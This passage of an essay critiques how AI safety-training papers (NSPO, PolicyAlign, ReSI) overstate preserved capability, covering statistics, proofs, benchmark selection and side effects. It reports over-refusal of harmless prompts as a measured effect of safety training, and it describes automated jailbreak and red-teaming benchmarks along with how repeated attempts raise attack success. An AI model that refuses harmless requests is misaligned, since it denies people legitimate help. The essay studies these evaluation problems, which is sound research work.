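Nobody outside the team can see which results flipped, but a reader can work out that at most about 85 did, because a result can flip only if one of the two versions lost the comparison. With 85 flips, a net loss of 23 or 24 has a one-sided p-value below 0.01, and with fewer flips the evidence would be stronger. So the choice of prompts is a poor explanation for the drop, although variation between training runs could account for some of it.

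AlpacaEval is also the paper's only benchmark of instruction following, which the abstract lists among the things NSPO does not sacrifice. For Llama, the only evidence for that part of the claim is therefore the benchmark with the largest loss. AlpacaEval measures the percentage of comparisons won rather than accuracy, so a reader who took "accuracy" literally could exclude it. The paper would then have no evidence for the abstract's claim about instruction following.

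BFPO scored higher than NSPO on six of the seven ability benchmarks with Llama, and on four with Qwen. This may be because BFPO's training data includes examples of helpfulness as well as safety. However, BFPO is much less safe than NSPO on SORRY-Bench and ALERT. W-DOOR was nearly as safe as NSPO on average with Qwen, but its GSM8K score fell from 81.65 to 57.85. NSPO's combination of safety and ability is therefore a strength, but a claim about the trade-off would have described it better than a claim of no loss.

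Niu and colleagues report no over-refusal scores in either table or elsewhere in the paper. Yet they warn in the introduction that a very safe model may refuse harmless questions, and their appendix includes the judge's instructions for OR-Bench, which tests for this. The omission matters especially for this method because the reward comes from a safety classifier and a refusal is always safe, so nothing in the reward discourages the model from refusing too much.

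### Why the proof does not guarantee accuracy

The abstract also contains a mathematical claim, that the researchers "theoretically prove that NSPO preserves the model's original core capabilities". The proof is short. A layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. Niu and colleagues run some general tasks through the base model and collect the inputs that reach the layer as the columns of a matrix K, so the layer's outputs on those tasks are WK. Training changes the weights by some amount Δ. If ΔK = 0, then

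(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the outputs on those tasks stay exactly the same. Changes with this property make up the "null space" in the method's name.

To keep each safety update inside the null space, the researchers compute the matrix KKᵀ. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of possible inputs, and each eigenvalue measures how large the collected inputs are along that direction. The researchers keep only the part of each update that lies along directions with eigenvalues near zero.

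The algebra is right, but its conclusion applies only to the outputs of one layer on one set of inputs. The claim of "no loss of accuracy on general tasks" requires several further assumptions.

The first is that the sampled inputs stand in for all general tasks. K comes from 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and programming. A question about law or history may use directions that those examples don't, and the method can change the model's behaviour in those directions. Even on a familiar kind of question, each word the model writes creates new inputs that the sample may not contain. The researchers cite the same source for the general instructions as for AlpacaEval, so the projection should have protected that kind of task fairly well, but it is where Llama lost most.

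*DNAlign* (2026), a later paper whose method also uses a null space, provides some evidence that the sample size matters. It tested different numbers of samples on Vicuna-7B, found that some made the projection severely unstable, and settled on 20,000. Another model or method may need a different number, but 1,000 is not obviously enough.

The second assumption is that the update avoids the used directions completely. In practice, eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, as Niu and colleagues explain in a footnote, so they treat any eigenvalue up to 0.0005 as if it were. The change in the layer's outputs is then small instead of zero. With ‖·‖² for the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, its size is limited by

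‖ΔK‖² ≤ 0.0005 × ‖Δ‖²

This limit is tight for a single layer. But a language model has dozens of layers, small errors in each layer carry into the next, and the limit loosens as the weights move further. The researchers observed that NSPO moved the weights further than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, which applies the projected update directly to the weights. Many training programs instead use an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each entry of the update separately and can push it out of the null space. The settings for NSPO also include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step regardless of the null space, although its effect would be negligible at the paper's learning rate.

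A second theorem, about safety, shows only that some step size exists for which the projected update does not make the safety objective worse. The theorem would hold even if the null space contained nothing useful for safety, because the update would then be zero. The evidence that NSPO makes models safer comes from the experiments.

In reporting their tests, the researchers write that a larger sample protects ability better but makes the model less safe, and that a higher cutoff does the reverse. If the theorem guaranteed accuracy, neither setting could affect ability. Their figures barely support these trends, however. As the sample grew from 512 to 2,048, the average of the seven ability scores went from 58.8 to 59.3, 59.4 and 59.2, which is not the "consistent improvement" they describe. Changing the cutoff by a factor of 100 moved the average by only 0.2 points. All of these tests used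 Qwen, which had lost almost no ability, so they can't explain the losses on Llama.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who use a similar projection, describe the limits of such proofs well in one passage, although they refer to a theoretical guarantee elsewhere. They write that the mathematics gives a first-order account of each step "rather than a global guarantee of safety or capability preservation". They also list causes of lost ability that no projection addresses, such as poorly chosen training data and badly calibrated refusals.

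### A tolerance without a value

Niu and colleagues came close to stating a margin. They define the goal of safety training as the safest model that satisfies

ability after training ≥ ability of the base model − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a "small tolerance" for lost ability. This is just what a preservation claim needs, but the paper never gives ε a value. A few lines later, the same letter appears in the formula for reinforcement learning, where it limits how far one update can change the model's answers. That ε has a value, 0.2, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the tolerance.

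NSPO's measured drop on AlpacaEval for Llama was 2.92 points, so it would have failed with a tolerance of 1 point. A tolerance of 3 points would also have been too small, because the true drop could well be more than 3. On the other benchmarks, every measured loss was under 1 point. Readers would have learned more from a sentence that gave a tolerance and named the exception than they do from the theorem.

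### How the wording changes within the NSPO paper

The claims become weaker from the abstract to the results section:

| Part of the paper | Safety | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "outperforms existing methods by a large margin" | "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks" |
| Introduction | "outperforms existing methods significantly" | "almost no performance degradation" |
| Results | "comparable performance over all safety benchmarks" | "slight impact on the general capabilities" |

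In the results section, the researchers add that most drops are within 1%, with a few exceptions of up to 2.67%. Their table shows only one exception, a drop of 2.92 points for Llama on AlpacaEval. They deserve credit for disclosing the drops, and "almost no performance degradation" would have fitted the data well enough in the abstract too.

The text sometimes understates the results in the tables and sometimes overstates them. In the results section, Niu and colleagues report that NSPO lowered attack success by up to 7.32 points on HarmBench and 1.02 on ALERT, but their table shows reductions of 13.33 and 7.81 points on Qwen. An attempt to exaggerate wouldn't explain understated gains, so the text most likely describes an earlier version of the table.

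The abstract also claims that NSPO needs only 40% of the human-annotated data in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. The appendix supports this for Qwen, where training on all the data gave similar results (20.68% against 21.82% on SORRY-Bench, for example, and 0.34% against 0.00% on HarmfulQA). But the rewards come from Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, so the human labels seem to play little part in the training. Calling NSPO "data-efficient" also means not counting the data used to train that classifier.

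### PolicyAlign, where most of the wording holds

Wu and colleagues write in the abstract of PolicyAlign (June 2026) that it "consistently improves safety while maintaining low over-refusal and preserving general capabilities". The main table has no spreads, so step 4 is impossible and the reader has to rely more on the number of items.

The first part of the claim holds against the base model, since attack success fell in all 12 safety cells. The smallest improvement is one prompt out of 520, on AdvBench with the 14-billion-parameter model, which had almost no room to improve. The largest is on WildJailbreak, one of the two jailbreak benchmarks, where the attack success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 62.26% to 12.40%.

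PolicyAlign beats the best rival in four cells, ties it in six and loses to it in two. All six ties are on the two benchmarks of plain harmful requests, where several methods are at or near zero. Both losses are on WildJailbreak, where supervised fine-tuning does better by about 35 prompts out of 2,000 on one model and about 4 on another. All four wins are on the jailbreak benchmarks, three of them on Fortress.

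Each number below is the change from the base model in correct answers or, for XSTest, in harmless prompts answered. The last three columns come from the same paper, in which Wu and colleagues also ran NSPO.

| Benchmark (items) | PolicyAlign, 3B | PolicyAlign, 7B | PolicyAlign, 14B | NSPO, 3B | NSPO, 7B | NSPO, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (12,032) | +43 | −54 | +43 | −24 | −101 | −65 |
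| GPQA-Diamond (198) | +1 | +4 | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| MATH500 (500) | −3 | +4 | 0 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| XSTest (250) | −5 | −14 | −15 | −21 | −24 | −22 |

PolicyAlign's ability scores rise in six cells, fall in two and tie in one, so they show no pattern of small losses. MMLU-Pro provides the best evidence because it is so large. At a flip rate of 10%, the results rule out a loss of 1 point on all three models, and even at 20% they rule out a loss of 2 points. This applies only to the specific models the researchers trained, since the table gives one result for each.

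GPQA-Diamond adds much less evidence. Wu and colleagues print the best score for each model in bold, and two of the bold GPQA scores, for the smallest and the largest model, beat the base model by one question. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about 49 or 50 right out of 198. The smallest model got 47 right before training and 48 afterwards, so it had no measurable ability on this benchmark to preserve. The 7-billion-parameter model got 52 right before training and 56 afterwards, which is not clearly better than guessing either. Only the largest model's GPQA score tests whether ability survived training.

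### "Maintaining low over-refusal"

The over-refusal part of the PolicyAlign claim has the weakest support of the three. Full compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest fell on every model, by 2.0, 5.6 and 6.0 percentage points. The largest model failed to comply fully with 9 of the 250 prompts before training and 24 afterwards.

The method for bounding the number of flipped prompts works here too. The 7-billion-parameter model failed on 14 prompts before training and 28 afterwards, so at most 42 can have flipped. Even if all 42 did, the p-value for a net loss of 14 would be about 0.02. For the largest model, it would be below 0.01. The smallest model's net loss of five prompts could be due to chance.

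"Maintaining" suggests that the refusal rate stayed the same, but the results show that PolicyAlign's over-refusal was low compared with its rivals'. It complied with more harmless prompts than every rival on all three models, beating the next best by 6.4, 3.6 and 2.8 points. Wu and colleagues describe this correctly in the results section, where they write that PolicyAlign "mitigates over-refusal compared with existing alignment methods". Adding "compared with existing alignment methods" to the abstract would have fixed the problem.

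Two of the other XSTest scores in the table don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts. The rival method that combines reinforcement learning with the written policy scores 79.4% on one model and 86.2% on another, which would mean complying with 198.5 and 215.5 of the 250 prompts. A typing error or a different way of scoring could explain this, and no conclusion about PolicyAlign or NSPO depends on it.

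### What happened when a rival team ran NSPO

In the rerun by Wu and colleagues, NSPO scored below the base model in eight of nine ability cells. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen 2% of the time. The cells are not independent, though, since two of the models belong to the same family and all three answered the same questions. Outside GPQA-Diamond, where two models were close to guessing, NSPO scored lower in all six cells.

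Each loss is small, at most about 1 point. On MMLU-Pro, chance could easily explain why the smallest model got 24 fewer questions right, but it probably doesn't explain the 7-billion-parameter model's drop of 101, assuming 10% of answers changed between right and wrong. These results fit "almost no performance degradation" much better than "without sacrificing accuracy".

The over-refusal results are more serious. Compliance on XSTest fell by 8.4, 9.6 and 8.8 points, and each drop has a p-value below 0.01 even with the largest possible number of flips. On average, the three models failed to comply fully with about one harmless prompt in 17 before NSPO training and one in seven after it. One would expect a reward based only on safety to increase over-refusal, but Niu and colleagues did not report this increase.

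The rerun also bears on the claim of state-of-the-art safety. Of the four rivals that involved training, NSPO had the highest average attack success rate on all three models, though the differences were small. On the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, its rate was 8.15%, against 7.50% for the best of the four. The rival that used reinforcement learning with a written policy, without null-space projection, was safer than NSPO and kept at least as much ability on average, but it refused more harmless prompts.

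The rerun is not conclusive evidence about NSPO. Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had little incentive to find the best settings for NSPO. They may have used different training data, and only one of their three models, Qwen2.5-7B, appears in the original paper. They also used different benchmarks and judges for harmful answers.

The untrained Qwen model's scores show how much such differences can matter. The model solved 74.8% of the MATH problems in tests by Niu and colleagues, but only 53.4% of MATH500, a selection from the same collection, in tests by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut off long solutions. Under such a limit, a method that changes the length of a model's answers can change the model's score even if its ability stays the same.

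However, the rerun doesn't seem designed to make NSPO look bad. On all three models, NSPO led to compliance with more harmless prompts than the other trained rivals did, and Wu and colleagues use two other methods as their examples of over-refusal. The size of the drop on XSTest is also hard to attribute to details of the evaluation, because the base model was tested under the same conditions. Poor settings could still have caused the drop, and running XSTest or OR-Bench on the models that Niu and colleagues trained themselves would test this.

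## From the benchmarks tested to safety in general

An abstract can match every cell of its tables and still claim too much, because a conclusion such as "makes language models safer without loss of ability" goes beyond the benchmarks tested. It needs further premises:

- The authors did not choose the benchmarks or the rivals because of how the results came out.
- The benchmarks measure what their names suggest.
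- The method did no damage that the authors failed to test for.
- Other models, graders and uses would give similar results.

A results table can't confirm any of these.

### Choosing benchmarks and rivals

Anyone who can pick a few benchmarks from a large collection can make many methods look good. The best measurements of this come from forecasting, where researchers predict quantities such as road traffic or tourist numbers. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 methods on a collection of standard datasets and then searched for small selections that would favour each one. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. With four datasets, 6 of the 13 methods could rank first and 10 could reach the top three. With three, 12 could reach the top three, and with six, 10 still could. One neural network ranked anywhere from first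 to last depending on the dataset, yet it would have ranked first overall on six well-chosen datasets.

These figures show how much selection could distort a comparison, but not how often authors do it on purpose. Roque and colleagues count a small random choice as cherry-picking too, because it can be just as unrepresentative.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) illustrates the point with a deliberately bad method, throwing away the first quarter of every data series before comparing it with others. This method beat the ordinary one on all 20 datasets that the researchers picked from their archive. If the two methods were equally good, this one would win all 20 comparisons about once in a million tries, so the result would be overwhelming evidence under a sign test. But a sign test is valid only if the datasets weren't picked by their results, and these were.

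Much milder selection can be enough to produce a claim of superiority on every benchmark. Suppose a new method and its rival are equally good, and the authors compare them on 12 benchmarks, each of which is a coin toss. The new method has a 61% chance of winning at least six. If the authors then reported only six wins, they could write "better on every benchmark". If they had committed to six benchmarks in advance, the chance of winning all six would have been 1 in 64.

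Selection can also happen while researchers develop a method. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, also called ReSI, that makes a model safer in rounds. Automated attacks find harmful requests that the model will answer, a search tries several ways of training on them, and the best resulting version goes into the next round. Zheng and colleagues chose the best version partly by its scores on samples of three benchmarks that also appear in the final results. They disclose this in an appendix and write that the results on those benchmarks "are not independent held-out evidence". They did not use X-Teaming, another of their benchmarks, to choose between versions, so the results on it deserve more weight.

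Authors have just as much freedom in choosing which methods to compare with their own. They can pick weak or outdated ones, like the baselines in the 2009 study by Armstrong and co-authors, or run good ones with poor settings. This can happen without bad intentions, since researchers know their own method best and tend to spend the most time tuning it. Technical decisions about scoring can also matter. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) kept the data and the forecasting methods fixed and changed only the evaluator's decisions. They argue that the design of a benchmark often affects which method wins more than the quality of the methods does.

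Outsiders can rarely tell how authors chose their benchmarks. A list taken unchanged from an earlier paper by other people is reassuring, because they could not have known the new results.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Nobody can measure "safety" or "reasoning" directly, as one can measure height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of it: benchmarks for the same quality should broadly agree with each other, and they should be distinguishable from benchmarks for other qualities. A harmlessness score that only reflected how often a model refuses would lack the second sign.

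Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" given as an example. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The 16.0% is also not an estimate for papers that propose safety methods, since the review covered papers that introduce benchmarks, but the validity of a safety method's results is still limited by the validity of the benchmarks used to test it.

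The results in *ReSI* depend on how it defines a successful attack. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The grading instructions assign a 4 to answers that include "explicitly prohibited content" without fully doing what the user wanted, so these answers count as successful defences, just like refusals. A lower threshold would have produced higher attack success rates and might have changed the ranking of the methods. On XSTest, the grader checked only whether the model had complied with a harmless request, so a factually wrong answer could still get full marks.

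The safety results themselves allow a rough check of validity. These are the attack success rates of four models before and after ReSI training, in percent:

| Model | WildJailbreak (2,000 requests) | HarmBench (400) | H-CoT (50) | X-Teaming (159) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safin | 2.10 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 82 → 6 | 64.78 → 43.40 |
| Qwen | 11.05 → 0.45 | 3.75 → 0.00 | 72 → 4 | 80.50 → 16.98 |
| DeepSeek | 35.15 → 0.70 | 33.25 → 2.00 | 100 → 0 | 98.74 → 37.74 |
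| Ministral | 85.15 → 2.60 | 53.50 → 3.00 | 98 → 18 | 100.00 → 27.67 |

Before training, the models ranked in the same order on WildJailbreak, HarmBench and X-Teaming, with Safin the safest and Ministral the least safe. This suggests that the three benchmarks measure something in common. But Safin failed on only 1 of the 400 HarmBench requests and on 103 of the 159 X-Teaming ones. Its HarmBench result was therefore poor evidence that it was safe, though good evidence that it was safer than Ministral. X-Teaming adapts its attack to the model's answers over a conversation, and tests of this kind generally find failures that fixed lists of requests miss.

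After training, the benchmarks no longer ranked the models in the same order. Safin had the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak and the highest on X-Teaming. One likely reason is that the training used requests from WildJailbreak's training set, which brought every model's attack success rate on that benchmark close to zero. Safin, Qwen and DeepSeek gave only 7, 9 and 14 harmful answers to WildJailbreak's 2,000 requests, so their order on it means very little.

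### One try or every try

Most benchmarks ask each question once, so their scores measure how often a model is right on average, not how reliably it gets the same question right. Two models could both score 90% on a test of 100 questions if one always gets the same 90 right and always fails the other ten, while the other has a 90% chance of getting each question right. If each question were asked four times, the first model would be right all four times on 90% of the questions, and the second on about 66% (0.9⁴). A safety method that turned the first model into the second would make it less reliable without changing its usual score.

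Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions. Each model answered every question six times, and from these answers the researchers calculated the chance that four tries at one question would all succeed. For a question with c correct answers out of six, this is

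(number of ways to choose 4 of the c correct answers) / (number of ways to choose 4 of all 6 answers)

With five correct answers out of six, the chance on a single try is 83%, but the chance of four successes in four tries is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the chance of getting all 16 tries in a family right. Here are three of the 18 models, in percent:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
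|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. The gap between the first and last models in the table grew from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 points on the strictest measure. Part of that gap comes from over-refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 refused these harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its one-try score by at most 1.6 points but its score for whole families by 4.4 points.

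Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so ordinary questions would probably produce smaller gaps. They also did not compare models before and after safety training. Their results show that single-try scores can hide unreliability, but not that safety methods cause it.

Repeated attempts also raise an attack's chance of success. If a model has a 2% chance of answering a certain harmful request each time, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

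### Floor effects

Sometimes the base model does so well on a safety benchmark that no method could improve on it much, which is called a floor effect. In the ReSI experiment, Safin gave one harmful answer to HarmBench's 400 requests before training and one afterwards. The two benchmarks of plain harmful requests in the PolicyAlign experiment were nearly as uninformative for some models.

McNemar's test shows how low is too low. Suppose the base model gives k harmful answers and the new method prevents all of them without causing any others. All k flips are then improvements, and the one-sided p-value is

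(1/2)^k

The smallest p-value a method can reach is 0.0625 if the base model gives four harmful answers and 0.031 if it gives five. Even a perfect method therefore can't produce a significant result at the 5% level unless the base model gives at least five harmful answers. That means an attack success rate of at least 1.25% on a benchmark with 400 requests and at least 5% on one with 100.

An author can truthfully say that a method was "never worse" on a longer list of benchmarks by including some whose results could hardly have come out differently. Relative reductions are also misleading when rates are already close to zero, since "halves attack success" might describe a change from two harmful answers to one. Even though Qwen gave no harmful answers to 400 HarmBench requests after ReSI training, the true rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as about 0.75%.

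An ability benchmark can't show that a model lost capability if the base model was already doing no better than guessing, as the smallest PolicyAlign model was on GPQA-Diamond.

### Side effects that the usual benchmarks miss

Safety methods can change behaviour that their authors never thought to test. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such changes in steered models. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, with aims such as less hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) or less social bias. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets, most of which had nothing to do with the aim. Their measure of side effects is

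√(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over the datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. The measure therefore shows how much a model changed, whether for better or worse, and random variation alone would make it greater than zero.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, and in moral and political judgments. These changes exceeded 10 points on the Llama model and reached about 5 on the other two. Steering against hallucination moved the models' political answers by as much as 28 points to the left or 25 to the right, depending on the model. On Qwen, one version of steering against bias improved the score on one kind of bias but could worsen it on another.

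Someone proposing one of these methods might test it on the usual science and reasoning questions and accurately report almost no loss, but those are the abilities that steering changed least.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect between two dimensions of cultural values. Steering a model along one dimension also moved it 0.72 to 0.81 times as much along the other.

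*SteeringSafety* provides less evidence about methods that make models refuse more. Siu and colleagues steered refusal only in the direction that makes models answer harmful requests. They had two reasons. The unsteered models already had attack success rates below 5%, leaving little room to measure a reduction, and steering towards refusal tends to make models refuse everything.

Unlearning is an even clearer example. It is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as information that could help someone make biological weapons. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model to which another team had applied an unlearning method called RMU. They took keywords from 200 of the biology texts used for unlearning and had a language model turn them into harmless questions on nearby subjects. They then removed any questions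 that could be answered from the texts, which left 105. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| Harmless questions on nearby subjects (out of 10) | 7.85 | 4.50 |

The first four rows would support a claim of almost no lost ability. In the last row, 46% of the answers received the lowest possible grade after unlearning, while none had before. The unlearned model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences. This would be a serious loss for a biology student, but an average over general benchmarks would barely show it.

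The abstract's more dramatic figure, that "up to 98.7%" of test cases produced irrelevant or nonsensical answers, comes from another set of 75 questions. A program found these by searching for questions that the unlearned model answered badly. The figure shows that many such questions exist but not how often a user would meet one, so selection can exaggerate harm as well as success.

Standard benchmarks sometimes detect this kind of damage. When Ko and colleagues tried three other unlearning methods on a different model, between 32% and 75% of the answers about nearby subjects got the lowest grade, and scores on ARC-Easy fell by 3 to 11 points. The researchers tried to repair the gaps in one of the unlearned models by training it on the questions it had failed. Its answers to those questions improved, but some harmful answers returned and a new search found further gaps.

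The damage from safety training can also depend on what came before it. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason improved its reasoning but made it less safe. Safety training afterwards restored its safety but weakened its reasoning somewhat. Of the two safety datasets tested, the one that made the model safer also weakened its reasoning more, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). A paper that measured only safety after the last stage would have reported an improvement and missed the loss in reasoning.

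### From one model to the next

A method may preserve one model's abilities and damage another's. Zheng and colleagues compared ReSI with two rivals, A3 and MAGIC. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points on GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) and MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions on academic subjects):

| Model | ReSI, GPQA | ReSI, MMLU-Pro | A3, GPQA | A3, MMLU-Pro | MAGIC, GPQA | MAGIC, MMLU-Pro |
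|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.0 | −0.8 | +2.5 | −0.7 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 | −6.1 | −6.8 |
| Safin | +1.5 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +0.3 | not run | not run |
| Ministral | −5.1 | −3.3 | −4.5 | −4.7 | −3.0 | −2.9 |

Three of the four models kept their scores under ReSI, but Ministral lost 5.1 points on one benchmark and 3.3 on the other. Ministral's loss doesn't show in the four-model averages, which changed by only +0.1 and −0.7 points. Under MAGIC, DeepSeek lost more than 6 points on each benchmark and Qwen lost none, so a test on Qwen alone would have suggested that MAGIC preserves capability.

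Ministral's loss under ReSI, 43 fewer correct answers out of 1,198, is probably real. Even if 20% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.003, or about 0.01 after correcting for singling out the worst of four models. Ministral also lost ability under all three methods, which suggests that this model is easier to damage. However, all three comparisons use the same single run of the base model, and a lucky score in that run would make every method look worse. Zheng and colleagues warn that single runs do not establish statistical significance.

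ReSI sets a tolerance of 3 points for lost ability, but applies it only to following instructions and answering harmless requests, so it could not detect a loss in science or general knowledge. The samples are also very small. Each ability is tested on 50 prompts, so one prompt is worth 2 points, and a model passes if it complies with one fewer harmless request than before but fails if it complies with two fewer.

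"ReSI" also refers to a different training recipe for each model, because the search picks a new one each time. The recipes for DeepSeek and Safin included 15% to 20% general-purpose examples, which may have protected those two models' abilities. Ministral's recipe had none, but Qwen's had none either, so these examples can't be the whole explanation.

Zheng and colleagues write in the abstract that ReSI works "while largely preserving general capabilities". "Largely" describes these results fairly, and in the results section they mention Ministral's larger losses.

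The ranking of methods can also change with the purpose and the data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared four common ways of training a model on preferences: PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO on safety, and PPO on combining short answers with helpful alternatives to harmful requests. ORPO's safety score dropped sharply on datasets that differed from its training data, which a test on familiar data alone would have missed. The paper used only one base model, an early 7-billion-parameter Llama, so its rankings may not hold for newer models.

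### "Every paper has to stop somewhere"

Authors can fairly reply that no paper can test every model, language and subject. Extra benchmarks take time and money, and each one added makes it harder to confirm a claim about all of them. A critic can always name another test that a paper left out.

The reply is a good defence of using a short list of benchmarks, but it does not justify a conclusion beyond that list. Authors who test only three capability benchmarks can still say that those three scores did not drop.

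Researchers can often predict from how a method works what it might damage. Removing knowledge of dangerous biology may also remove knowledge of harmless biology. Rewarding only safety may cause over-refusal, as NSPO seems to have done on XSTest, and steering one behaviour may shift others. One test for the likely damage can reveal more than adding several general benchmarks.

A bounded claim specifies the tests, the models and the comparison, and includes important exceptions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues partly do this when they write that their method improves the "observed safety–utility trade-off over standard baselines". "Observed" limits the claim to their experiments, and "over standard baselines" gives the comparison.

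For ReSI, a bounded version might read:

Across four models and four safety benchmarks, ReSI lowered attack success in 15 of 16 cases and left it unchanged in the other. On X-Teaming, which was not used in training or selection, average attack success fell from 86% to 31%. On three models, science and knowledge scores fell by less than 1 point or rose. On Ministral, the science score fell by 5 points and the knowledge score by 3.

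Authors who expect the result to hold more widely can add a sentence saying so and giving their reasons. Zheng and colleagues have some good reasons, since their four models differ in design and in how safe they were to begin with, and the gains extended to a kind of attack that the training did not include.

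## How common overstatement is and who detects it

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety papers overclaim. The nearest figures come from machine learning and science more broadly, and none measures the share of abstracts that claim more than their papers' results support.

### How often abstracts mention the state of the art

Phrases are much easier to count than overclaims. For *Position*, Oh searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 for "state of the art" and its variants. The table shows the percentage of abstracts containing the phrase in three of those years.

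| Conference | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 22 | 21 | 23 |
| ICLR | 29 | 30 | 24 |
| NeurIPS | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| AAAI | 37 | 39 | 36 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| ACL (language) | 33 | 28 | 20 |

Oh writes that the share of abstracts with the phrase frequently exceeds 30%. It did so in 13 of the 30 combinations of conference and year, but in 2025 only at AAAI and CVPR. Across all six conferences, the share fell from 33% in 2021 to 29% in 2025, but the number of abstracts with the phrase more than doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974, because the conferences grew.

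These figures measure how often the phrase appears, not how often it is wrong, since many of the papers may have had good evidence for it. A keyword search also counts uses that don't claim to beat a rival method, such as "Our attack breaks state-of-the-art models". As Oh points out, the search misses equivalents such as "achieves the best performance", and it doesn't cover preservation claims. The 29% can't be multiplied by the 52% of leaderboard comparisons that failed one of Oh's checks, because the leaderboards and the conference papers are separate samples.

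### Scoring claims with RIGOURATE

RIGOURATE, the automatic detector that James and colleagues released in January 2026, comes closer to measuring overclaims themselves. They collected 872 papers (659 from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS) from OpenReview, a website that publishes papers along with their reviews. Eight language models then labelled the papers in three stages:

1. **Finding claims.** The models read each sentence of the abstract and introduction and voted on whether it stated one of the paper's own contributions. This gave 10,641 claims, or about 12 per paper.
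2. **Finding evidence.** The models picked out the sentences, tables and figures in the rest of the paper that supported each claim. Only the five models that can read images judged the tables and figures.
3. **Scoring.** Each model scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review in view.

The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found that the models had correctly sorted over 98% of 200 sentences in the first stage and over 91% of 100 pairs of claims and evidence in the second.

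The average of all the scores for a claim became its label, and James and colleagues tested how well other models could predict these labels. Their main measure of agreement is

2 × covariance / (variance of the predictions + variance of the labels + (difference between their means)²)

This measure reaches 1 only if every prediction equals its label. It falls if a model scores every claim too harshly, even though an ordinary correlation can still be high.

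| Model | Agreement | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.323 | 0.428 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the text | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.153 |

Training made a small model the best detector of the group, and access to the tables and figures helped. But its predictions have a correlation of 0.649 with the labels, so they account for only about 42% of the variation. Its average error of 0.15 is hardly better than that of Ovis2-34B, which had no special training. A detector this rough can help rank claims for closer reading, but it can't settle whether a particular claim is overstated. The researchers say much the same and warn against rejecting a paper because of a high score.

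### What makes a claim score as overstated

In a case study, James and colleagues rewrote a claim from a paper on how training changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model. (One of the RIGOURATE researchers had also written that paper.) The evidence stayed the same, but the detector's score depended heavily on the wording:

| Wording of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
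| The researchers "formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| Embeddings show a "consistent inward movement", which "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
| Embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas are "now better defined" | 0.2 |
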